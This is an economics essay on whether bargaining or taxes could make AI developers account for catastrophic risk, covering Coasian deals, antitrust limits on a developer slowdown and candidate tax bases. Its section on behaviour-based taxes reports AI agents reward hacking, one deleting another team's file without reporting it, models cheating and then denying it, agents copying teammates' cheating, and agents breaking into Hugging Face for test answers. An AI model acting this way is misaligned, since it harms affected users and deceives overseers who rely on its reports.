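The deal among the twenty people could either succeed or almost always fail. If eight people each know that the deal needs them, all eight will pay, since seven could raise only $70, but nothing determines which eight they are. If instead each of the twenty joins at random, with the probability that makes joining and staying out equally attractive, that probability is less than 5%, and eight or more people join in only about one in 700,000 attempts.

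Dixit and Olson also find that very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient result. Here, if taking part costs each person more than 63 cents in time and trouble, the eight payers will stay out too. Cheap agents would remove this difficulty but not the main one, because an agent that serves its owner faithfully has the same reason to stay out as the owner does.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) describes an experiment in which groups fell short of the efficient result, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly when the groups were larger. Letting people talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate, which is discouraging for a scheme whose main advantage is that agents can talk quickly and easily.

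Agents could try a contract that takes effect only if all twenty people sign and pay $3.75 each. Nobody could then get restraint for free, and each person who signed would be $6.25 better off. But if one person refuses, restraint is still worth $190 to the other nineteen, so they have good reason to drop the condition and pay without him. Anyone who expects this can refuse to sign and still get restraint for free.

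A similar problem arises even when the people who pay can shut out those who don't. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, imagine two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. If one family refuses to discuss it, the other does best to buy the poor cable and later sell access for 10, half of what access is worth to the family that refused. That family then gains 10 instead of 8, the buyer gains 5, and their combined gain falls from 16 to 15.

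Ellingsen and Paltseva assume that a family that shuts out offers also gives up the chance to make its own binding offer first, and they accept that this is debatable. But refusing offers is even more tempting when the good is protection from a worldwide catastrophe, because nobody can charge people for living in a world that has avoided extinction, whereas the family with the cable can at least charge for access.

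The incentive to pay is also weaker in a larger group. If 5.1 billion people paid the $50 billion to hold back Weil's model, each would pay $9.80 and gain 20 cents, while the other 2.9 billion would gain $10 each without paying. One person's refusal would make no noticeable difference. Governments deal with this by making everybody pay, and Dixit and Olson end by outlining a form of coercion that restores efficiency. A government could collect the money and pay the developer to hold back, but it would then have to decide what restraint is worth, which bargaining was supposed to avoid.

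### What each side keeps to itself

Suppose the public did manage to act as one buyer. The developer would still know its own expected profit and have a reason to exaggerate it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, worked out how much damage this kind of secrecy does. Their theorem is about one seller, one buyer and one indivisible thing. Each side knows what the thing is worth to itself but knows only a range for the other, the two ranges overlap, and the two values are unrelated. In these circumstances no bargaining procedure can meet all four of the following conditions:

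- The sale happens whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.
- Neither side can gain by misreporting its value.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

The theorem also covers ordinary haggling, in which everybody bluffs, despite its second condition. A broker could ask both sides for their true values in private, work out how each would have bluffed, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because the broker would already have chosen the bluff that suited that side best. So an honest procedure can achieve anything that haggling can. The same argument applies to software that haggles a million times faster than people do.

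Suppose the developer has the right to release its model and the public wants to buy that right. Each side knows only that the right's value to the other is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 billion. The best possible bargaining procedure then completes a deal only when the right is worth at least $25 billion more to the public than to the developer.

In one procedure that does this well, both sides name a price at the same time and, if the public's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If the model is worth $50 billion to the developer and would do the public $80 billion of harm, the developer's best strategy is to ask for $58.3 billion and the public's is to bid $61.7 billion, so they settle at $60 billion. But if the model is worth $60 billion to the developer, it asks for $65 billion and the deal fails, although a deal would have left the two sides $20 billion better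 off in total. On average, this procedure misses about 44% of the worthwhile deals and 16% of the possible gain. An outsider would have to contribute about $16.7 billion for all the worthwhile deals to go through.

Agents can't use cryptography to get around the theorem, because it can't prove what their owners really think. Krier suggests using it to let agents combine people's preferences without revealing them, but it can show only that an agent passed on what its owner entered, and the owner may have entered a bluff. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make some prices less transparent, so better software may help people conceal information as well as discover it.

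The theorem also assumes that each side knows its own value. The public can't know what restraint is worth without knowing the chance of a disaster, and the developer probably knows more about that than the public does.

The problem gets worse with more people. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much they stand to gain or lose. They prove that, under mild conditions, the chance that the group agrees on yes when yes is efficient falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that yes is efficient.

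For example, suppose a developer would gain $15 per person from a release but needs everyone's permission. People's losses range from nothing to $20 and average $10, so the release is worthwhile. But one claim among billions barely affects the total, so a person who would lose $2 risks very little by claiming $20. The developer then faces claims of nearly $20 per person and abandons the release.

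If the developer has the right to release, people bluff in the opposite direction, by saying that restraint is worth almost nothing to them. Nobody can then raise the $6.25 per person that would stop the release of Weil's model. Bluffing therefore blocks good releases when the public holds the right and lets bad ones through when the developer does.

Bargaining over many issues at once can help, because someone who claims to care enormously about all of them is not believable. Agents would be good at this. But this approach helps much less when one issue, the chance that everyone dies, outweighs all the others.

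*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes of AI, argues that even superintelligent bargainers could fail to reach a deal. Any price between $50 billion and $80 billion would leave both sides better off, but the developer prefers a high price and the public a low one. Each bargainer might have a policy of refusing offers it considers unfair, so that others can't exploit it, and the two may disagree about what is fair.

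People disagree about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. The average offer is typically 42% to 48% among Western university students, but it ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. AI agents that different companies trained separately might differ in the same way. They could bargain about which standard of fairness to use, but every standard favours one side, so they would face the same problem again.

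### Paying for safety or being paid for danger

Because so many deals would fail, it matters a lot who starts with the entitlement, and no agent can decide that. The law is currently too unsettled to support much trade. Someone who thinks a legislature may soon forbid a release won't pay the developer to cancel it, and a developer that thinks it is free to go ahead won't pay for permission.

The entitlement also changes the price people would consider fair. Economists distinguish willingness to pay, the most a person would give to remove a danger, from willingness to accept, the least they would take to put up with it. Suppose a woman who owns $20,000 faces a 1% chance that everyone will die. If her life is valued at $10 million, her expected loss is $100,000. She can't pay more than $20,000 if she has to buy her safety, but if the developer has to buy her consent, her wealth doesn't limit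 her price, and she might ask for $100,000 or refuse any sum.

If eight billion people each asked for $100,000 to accept the risk, the total would be $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. No developer could pay that, so the release would not happen if the public had the right to block it. If the developer had the right to release, the public could easily afford to pay it $50 billion not to. But people would have to overcome the temptation to let others pay, and if the developer stood to gain many trillions, they might not be able to match that sum.

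The two prices can also differ when the risk is small. Weil's figure of $10 per person for a one-in-a-million risk is based on an American value of life, and most people are much poorer than Americans. Suppose two billion people would pay $10 to stop the release and six billion would pay $1. That makes $26 billion, which isn't enough to stop it. But Krier notes that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. If they asked three times as much for their consent, the developer would have to pay $78 billion and would hold the model back.

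Krier leaves open whether agents should correct the endowment effect or represent people as they are. Correcting it might help people trade ordinary goods. But someone who refuses to sell a right not to be killed may not be making a mistake, and an agent that persuaded its owner to sell would mainly be helping the developer.

Another reason to be wary of giving the right to developers is that if one company received $55 billion for shelving a dangerous model, others would want to build dangerous models to receive the same. This problem doesn't arise in Coase's example of a farmer with one neighboring rancher, because the number of companies that could threaten the world isn't fixed. Giving the right to the public would remove this incentive, but it would also let individuals block releases that most people want.

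### People who aren't born yet

The sums so far count only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and those people can't negotiate, pay or sue.

Hauser (2025) explains in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* why cooperation with future generations is unusually hard. People alive now hold all the power and make the sacrifices, but most of the benefit goes to others later. People often help each other because they expect help in return, but anyone who helps future generations will be dead before those generations can return the favour.

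Living people care about later generations to some extent. Hauser describes experiments in which most people gave up some of their own money to benefit those who came after, though a minority who didn't could ruin the result for everyone. In an American study, people gave an average of $225 out of a $450 windfall to a charity that fights climate change, and only 6% gave nothing. So a bargain among the living would give future people some weight, but how much would depend on how generous the living feel, and even a person who cares about the future does better if somebody else pays to protect it.

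A trustee could bargain on behalf of future people. Courts already appoint guardians to speak for unborn heirs when a family wants to change the terms of a trust. The guardian's job is fairly clear, because the heirs will probably exist whatever the court decides and more money is better for them. A trustee's job in a negotiation over AI would be much less clear. The trustee might accept a payment and put it in a fund for later generations, but the fund would reward people who had come to no harm if nothing went wrong, and it would have nobody to pay if everyone died.

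The trustee's instructions would also decide the result in advance. As Hauser notes, if people today care strongly about future people and discount the future only a little, the total welfare at stake becomes extremely large. A trustee who followed that view would reject almost any chance of extinction at any price a developer could pay, while one told to discount the future heavily might agree for a small sum. Always refusing wouldn't necessarily serve future people well, because they might want the medicines that a powerful model could help discover. Whoever wrote the instructions, presumably a legislature, would be deciding how much risk to allow, and the negotiation would add little.

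Hauser suggests that in such problems AI could either take part in a market, for instance by cooperating with people in ways that encourage them to cooperate too, or help design the rules. An agent that represented future people would extend the first role. But Krier's agents learn what their owners want from the owners' conversations and habits, and people who don't exist yet have none. Hauser says researchers would need to base the AI's idea of fairness on moral theory or on evidence of what people think is fair, but both of these come from people alive today.

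An AI trustee would probably also run on a model made by one of the companies it was bargaining with. Hauser points to a similar conflict in climate policy, where AI's energy use could worsen the problem that AI is supposed to solve. A human trustee who could delay a release and demand evidence looks more useful than any agent, human or artificial, whose job is to name a price.

### Promises about a disaster

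Even if everyone agreed on a price, a developer that promised to compensate people after human extinction would never have to pay. So the public would need to be paid in advance, which agents could arrange easily enough.

Promises about what the developer will do are harder to verify. Suppose people pay a developer to cut its model's chance of causing extinction from one in a million to one in ten million. They will almost certainly see nothing happen, whether or not it does the work. The rancher's neighbour could count the steers, and a family can tell whether a truck drove down its street, but nobody can observe a change in such a tiny probability. A dishonest developer could keep the money and save the cost of the work, and buyers who expected this would offer little for safety.

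Krier's automated escrow has the same weakness, because someone has to choose a condition that software can check. Software might be able to check that a company did not train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, but it can't check that a model is ten times safer. Agents could watch computing meters and read engineering logs day and night for very little money, so they might make the first kind of promise much easier to police. But the developer would have to give them access, and it might refuse because the logs contain its trade secrets. The agents would also have to trust that the logs were complete.

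Contracts also depend on somebody strong enough to enforce them. Krier discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that people who hold government power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can hold them to the promise. Krier answers that public records of every deal and automatic audits would make it harder for a government to cheat.

That might restrain a government that has to face voters, but it would do less to restrain a developer whose AI had made it more powerful than the courts, or an AI that had escaped its developer's control. Promises to share the benefits of such a system, or to shut it down on request, are worth something only while somebody can still enforce them.

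### A deal among the developers

The leading developers could bargain with one another much more easily than with eight billion people. There are only a few of them, they have lawyers, and they understand the technology. They also have something to gain from a deal, since both rivals in the example based on Tan's model would have been better off if neither had released its AI. A binding promise to wait would end that race without a payment from the public.

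Bargaining among developers can fail when there are more than two of them. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that contracts between two parties lead to efficient results even when taking part is voluntary. With three or more, some parties may do better by staying out and benefiting from the agreement that the others make. A developer that stayed out of a slowdown would face a less dangerous race and have a better chance of winning it. Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest that shared ownership can prevent this, because people can't act alone with what they own jointly. For AI, that might mean putting the computing power for the riskiest training runs under joint control.

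Developers would also have to agree on how much each of them slows down. The leader would probably want everyone to slow by the same percentage, which would preserve its lead, while the others would prefer a fixed ceiling that let them catch up. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent conflict between rival AI systems, thinks developers may find some agreements easier to reach now than their AIs would later, because nobody yet knows whom an agreement will favour. It is less hopeful about close races, in which each company may commit itself before it sees what the other has chosen. A slowdown is harder still to agree on than the arrangements the Center has in mind, because a company can get ahead by secretly breaking it, whereas neither company gains by breaking an agreement to make their systems compatible.

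In the United States, such a deal might also be illegal. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down AI, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 calling on the industry to slow down together, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a statement, signed in July by senior employees of several laboratories, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally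 slow" development.

The subscribers object to a private agreement among rivals, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that a competitive market allows for responsibility as well as progress. The models of AI races suggest the opposite, since a company that slows down alone mostly cedes the market to a less careful one.

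The subscribers might not win. American antitrust law punishes agreements between rivals, and four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily made an agreement. But a real agreement would be legally risky even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' professional society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its defence that the ban protected the public from shoddy work.

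Huamani reports that Amodei's essay asked the US government to mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them, and that he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions about safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. That may be true of sharing test results or methods for securing models, but a promise to delay profitable products would probably need one.

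Even if the companies got permission, they would still be bargaining for themselves. In the Tan example, the winner earns $100 billion unless there is a disaster, releasing the AI costs $50 billion, and a disaster costs each of the two rivals $1 trillion. If the disaster would also kill everyone, and a life is worth $10 million, the risk at which a release stops being worthwhile depends on whose losses count.

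| Arrangement | Losses that count | Release goes ahead if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals race | Neither rival's, since waiting doesn't avoid them | 50% |
| Two rivals make a binding deal | Both rivals' | About 2.4% |
| A deal includes everyone alive | Everyone's | About one in 1.6 million |

A deal between the rivals would be much better than the race, since it would stop every release with a risk between 2.4% and 50%. But the two companies would still agree to a release with a 2% chance of killing everyone and share the profits. The benefits to customers, which the table leaves out, would have to reach about $1,600 trillion to justify that risk.

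The companies might also slow down to increase their profits, since a slowdown lets them charge more for old models and spend less on new ones. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety measure from a cartel. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between profit-seeking companies. The table gives some support to his complaint, but not to his confidence in competition.

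Amodei wrote that the government would not need to take part in the talks. In that case, nobody in them would represent the public. A government could instead grant a waiver only if the companies publish their agreement, let the government inspect it, and accept a limit on risk that the government sets. The agreement would then reflect the public's interests, but only those of that country's citizens, and the government would again have to choose how much risk to allow.

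## Does any taxable quantity track the risk?

A government that gave up on a bargain and taxed developers instead would need a tax base, the quantity it taxes. Climate policy has an unusually good one, the tonne of carbon dioxide, which inspectors can count even though economists disagree about how much damage it does. A tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, but AI has no comparable unit. As Weil pointed out on AXRP, some developers take more precautions than others with systems of the same size.

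Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each use 100 units of computing power to train a model. The careful developer's model has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone and the careless one's has a one-in-a-million chance, so the expected harms are $8 billion and $80 billion. A tax of $440 million a unit would raise $88 billion, which equals the total expected harm, but it would take $44 billion from each developer. The careful developer would pay more than five times what it should, and the careless one would pay about half. The careless developer could cut its bill only by making the model smaller, not by making it safer.

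A good tax base would be something inspectors can check and developers can't shrink without reducing the danger. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax based on a poor proxy for harm can undertax harmful activity and overtax useful activity.

### Computing power

Computing power is fairly easy to check, because cloud companies already record how much each customer uses and whether it goes into training models or running them. Governments have also used it as a rough guide to danger. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) reports that both the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI set thresholds based on training computation.

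The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, would tax training runs at a rate that climbs faster than their size, because he thinks the largest runs are the most dangerous. Such runs are also hard to hide. If a developer dodged the tax and then deployed its model, an inspector could still check whether anyone had paid it.

The same computing power produces a more capable model each year. Irwin and colleagues point out that if engineers halve the number of operations a model needs to write the code for a website, the tax on that website halves, although the website is worth as much as before. Similarly, if a developer found a way to reach a dangerous capability with half the computing power in training, it would pay half the tax for the same danger. The government would have to keep raising the rate to keep the tax on that danger constant.

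A tax on final training runs would also miss most experiments, which Calero estimates use about nine-tenths of a laboratory's research computing. A tax on all computing would cover them, but it would also cover safety tests and weather forecasts.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that a legislature could define taxable computing. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), he asks about a graphics chip that trains a language model, one that renders a video game and a phone that corrects spelling. He expects that companies would relabel their work under a narrow definition, that a broad one would tax everything with a processor, and that exemptions for medicine or national security would attract lobbyists. His objection is strong against a tax on computing in general, but weaker against a tax on a few enormous training runs, which are very different from rendering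 a video game.

### Data

Joshua Sammet and William Wale designed a tax specifically to reduce the risk of extinction, as an entry in an AI governance hackathon. Sammet and Wale didn't want to penalise medical research that uses a lot of data but poses no such risk, so they multiplied the amount of data by the size of the model. In its simplest form, the tax is

tax = k × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of bytes of new training data and k is a rate that the government sets. Models below a certain size would pay nothing.

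They illustrate the formula with a $1 billion tax on ChatGPT, about 200 times its training cost. ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters and, by their count, 45 terabytes of training text. At the same rate, the tax on a medical model with a million parameters and a terabyte of scans would be about $130.

But the bill depends heavily on how someone counts the data. Sammet and Wale had in mind GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Faivre and Cen put its training data at about 240 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Tokens average about four characters, so that is roughly one terabyte. The larger figure probably includes raw text that the developer collected but discarded. The tax on one terabyte would be about $20 million.

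The amount of data is also a weak guide to what a model learns. Sammet and Wale would let the tax rate vary with the type of data, so a government could charge more for virology papers than for novels, but inspectors would then have to know what was in the files. Models also improve by practising tasks and receiving scores, and can gain a great deal of skill this way with little outside data.

Sammet and Wale anticipated some ways developers might avoid the tax. A developer might train a model in small steps, so the tax would count all the data its earlier versions had used. Or it might change one number in a trained model and call it new, so they would count a model as new only if its training started from constant or random values. One reader suggested that a company could train the parts of a large model separately and combine them afterwards. Sammet and Wale doubted this would work for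 the most powerful systems.

Another reader had a deeper objection to the comparison with carbon. A thousand drivers do a thousand times as much harm as one, but the first company to build a model of a given power adds far more risk than later companies that only match it. The reader suggested taxing models according to how close they come to the best existing one. The reader also thought it would be simpler to make companies ask permission, since perhaps five, and at most about twenty, could meaningfully advance general AI. Economists like carbon taxes partly because no regulator could deal with billions of emitters one by one, but that reason mostly doesn't apply to so few AI developers.

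### Tokens and revenue

Customers already pay for many AI services by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to that bill to pay for the economic upheaval AI may cause, not to prevent catastrophe. They acknowledge that the token count is hard to check. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a company can under-report the total, secretly swap in a cheaper model, or generate reasoning that an auditor can't see.

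They would have cloud companies check the numbers against their own logs. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They acknowledge that reliable methods for the first two steps don't exist yet. A speaker quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* had the same worry: "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

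Even a perfect count of tokens would be a poor guide to danger. Students could harmlessly use a billion tokens on homework, while a few thousand could help someone make a pathogen. Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumers and exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. The exemption makes sense for raising money, but it would leave untaxed most of the AI that companies use for research, including research on stronger AI.

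A fixed fee for each request could even push developers in a dangerous direction. The programmer Brian Slesinsky once suggested such a fee to discourage people from leaving AI running in a loop. thezvi replied that it would favour the largest models, which need fewer requests. Suppose a small model does a job in ten requests at 5 cents each and a large one does it in a single $3 request. A fee of $1 a request would raise the cost of using the small model from 50 cents to $10.50, and the large one from $3 to $4. A percentage tax would keep the small model cheaper. At 10%, the prices would be 55 cents and $3.30.

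Revenue is easier to audit than tokens, since companies already keep accounts. But a developer could bundle AI with other products, sell it cheaply to an affiliate, or earn nothing from a dangerous model that it uses only in its own laboratory. Profit is currently an even worse tax base. According to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

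### Capabilities and behaviour

A government could test the model instead of counting inputs or sales. On AXRP, Filan raised the idea of a tax that depends on how many dangerous capabilities a model has. Such a tax would track the risk more closely than a tax on size, but if it rises in tiers, developers have a reason to stop just below each threshold. If the tax jumped from $1 billion to $20 billion when a model scored 80 on a test of biological skill, the developer would save $19 billion if the model scored 79 instead. The developer might lower the score by removing dangerous knowledge, which is what the government wants, or by training the model to do badly on that one test.

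Capability is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a very capable model may have good safeguards and behave reliably. A tax on measured misbehaviour would account for that, and there is now some data to base it on. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

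OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tax on Google's revenue would charge the same on a dollar earned from any of its models, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

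Cheating on a test is a long way from catastrophe, but Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that it may point to larger problems when the stakes are higher. The group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July was looking for test answers.

If the government charged $100 million for each percentage point of cheating, Gemini 3.8 Flash would owe $6.28 billion and Gemini 4 Neon $800 million. Google could therefore save $5.48 billion by lowering Flash's cheating rate to Neon's. It could make Flash more honest in general, or train it on tasks that resemble Gray Swan's until it passed. Both methods would reduce the tax by the same amount, but the second is probably cheaper. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software turned the pollution controls fully on only during official tests.

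Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that models can't memorise them during training, but a developer who knows what kinds of cheating the test covers can write similar tasks and train on those. This would also make the test less useful to everyone else, because a low score would no longer be good evidence that a model is safe. Surprise tests and checks on how a model behaves after release would make training to the test harder, though they would cost more and might require access to customers' data.

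The score also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A model taxed lightly because of its solo test results might therefore behave much worse when a customer runs it in a team.

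Asking the models doesn't help much in measuring the risk. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

A government would also have to decide how much weight to give each test. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but attempts to get past its safeguards against helping with biological weapons succeeded only about twice as often, at 6.2% against 2.9%. How much more tax Gemini's developer should pay depends on how much each kind of failure contributes to the risk of a catastrophe, which the scores don't measure.

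Weil thinks that if a government could measure a model's danger precisely before release, it could simply decide whether to allow the release. He accepts that a tax might still be useful because the benefits are uncertain.

### What the current proposals would tax

Lawmakers have proposed several AI taxes in 2026, and almost all of them use the easier bases. In August, Rep. Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill to tax tokens. His office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the tax as a way to pay for public jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov 2026) gives the starting rates. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes two proposals aimed at data centres. The fourth proposal in the table is a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders.

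| Proposal | What it would tax | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher | Public jobs |
| Draft by Sen. Ron Wyden | Gross receipts of data centre operators | Mainly people whom AI adoption hurts |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Rep. Andrea Salinas) | Electricity used by data centres, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands, waste clean-up and infrastructure |
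| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once | A public share of AI wealth |

None of these proposals would charge more for a more dangerous model. Casar's rate rises with unemployment. If the company in Weil's example earned its $100 billion, it would owe $3 billion at the starting rate whether its model carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction or none. Under Salinas's bill, the tax on a training run that used 100 million kilowatt-hours would be $1 million. The stated reason for the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is that the public should share in wealth that comes from a public resource, although the Act's phrase "systemically important AI activity" sounds like a measure of risk.

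Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists 34 tax options from proposals and existing laws. Ten apply to data centres, two to chips, three to data, ten to AI companies and their products, and four to automation, and the other five are general tax reforms. He wants taxes to raise money, make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and limit corporate power. None of the options taxes catastrophic risk, though a heavy tax on chips or tokens might slow AI development as a side effect.

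Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, include global security among the concerns that lawmakers hope to address with taxes. They think the debate turned to which tax to choose before settling what lawmakers want and what a tax can do about it. So far the closest things to a risk tax are proposals from outside government, such as those by Mallaby and Elbaum and by Sammet and Wale.

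### Does dearer computing make AI safer?

Even an imprecise tax might be worthwhile if it reduced the risk overall, but Albrecht thinks a tax on computing would do more harm than good. He relies mainly on the standard public finance result that governments shouldn't tax what businesses use to produce other things. Drug companies, weather services and banks that look for fraud all use computing, so a tax on it raises the cost of what they produce. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in Brookings' *A public finance framework for the age of AI* (2026), also distinguish between taxing final AI services and taxing the capital that produces them.

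That result concerns raising money efficiently and doesn't rule out a tax that corrects a harm. But Albrecht also argues that computing may have positive spillovers, meaning benefits to people who didn't pay for them. The industry can learn from each chip a manufacturer makes how to make the next one more cheaply, and inventors in other fields build on AI in ways its developers never expected. By Pigou's logic, such an activity deserves a subsidy. Albrecht isn't sure how large these spillovers are, since the chipmaker Nvidia may capture most of the benefits, and he is sceptical of claims about externalities in either direction.

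Both sides could be right, because different uses of computing have different effects. Suppose every unit brings $3 of benefits to outsiders, but one unit in ten goes into dangerous research and also causes $43 of expected harm. Ideally the government would subsidise the ordinary units by $3 and tax the dangerous ones by $40. If it has to choose a single rate, and both kinds of use respond equally to price, the best rate is a tax of $1.30. That makes ordinary uses such as weather forecasting slightly more expensive and barely affects the dangerous research.

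A tax confined to dangerous research could still backfire if developers cut their safety work too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with a model of a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, and a disaster costs all of them. The model uses two formulas:

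performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

- Safety is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.
- α and β are how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing.
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.
- A and B are how productive the developer is at each kind of work.

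When two identical developers compete, more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so θ has to be above 1, and a tax leads both developers to halve their computing for performance and for safety. If each developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, that chance rises to 85% if θ is 2 and falls to 77% if θ is 0.5. In both cases developers do less safety work and their AI is weaker by the same amount, but only when θ is 2 does the weaker AI make safety easier by enough to make up for the lost work.

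Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how performance grows with computing power far more than how safety does. If advanced AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more capable, as many people who worry about extinction expect, θ is probably high and the tax helps. If safety research mostly needs large experiments on whatever models exist, a tax could hurt it. The government could exempt safety research, but developers use the same chips for capabilities research and could claim the exemption for almost any work.

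Taxing careful developers at lower rates does not always reduce the risk. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large discount for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a modest discount for a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often makes things worse, partly because the rival takes less care in order to keep up.

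The results come from solving the model by computer for many settings rather than from a proof for all of them, so they describe how the model tends to behave. The model also includes only developers already in the race and doesn't let them leave or move, though a real tax might well make some of them move.

### Untaxed countries and open-weight models

Albrecht expects a tax in the United States alone to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity is cheap. Leddy reports similar warnings about data centres from the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute, two American think tanks that generally favour lower taxes. They mainly worry about lost investment, but a move abroad could also cancel any reduction in risk from the tax.

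Suppose a tax cuts risky training at home from 100 units to 60, but 30 of the lost 40 units reappear abroad. The world total falls by only 10. If the foreign laboratories are half as careful, and each unit there does twice the expected harm, total expected harm rises by 20%. A laboratory might not move to avoid a small tax, since it needs power, chips and skilled staff wherever it goes. But a tax large enough to stop a company from taking an $80 billion risk would also exceed the cost of moving.

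Irwin and colleagues avoid this problem for tokens by collecting the tax where the customer is. A company that served people in Greece would pay Greece, wherever its computers were. Foreign developers would then gain nothing by moving. But the tax would fall on use instead of training, and a catastrophe could start in a laboratory that had no customers in Greece. A country could also charge foreign developers for the computing used to train their models, as a condition of selling there. That would work only on companies that wanted its customers and opened their records. Powerful countries might retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the EU did with its privacy law.

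A tax on chip sales would be harder to avoid, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the tax would apply wherever the chips went. thezvi mentions this option and adds that it would help governments keep track of the hardware. But chip sales are even less closely tied to the danger than training runs are, since buyers may use the chips for anything.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to tax because there may be no seller, no bill and no cloud company to keep a log. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips, with monitoring built into the hardware, but they treat this as a research problem. A tax on commercial models would also make the free ones relatively cheaper.

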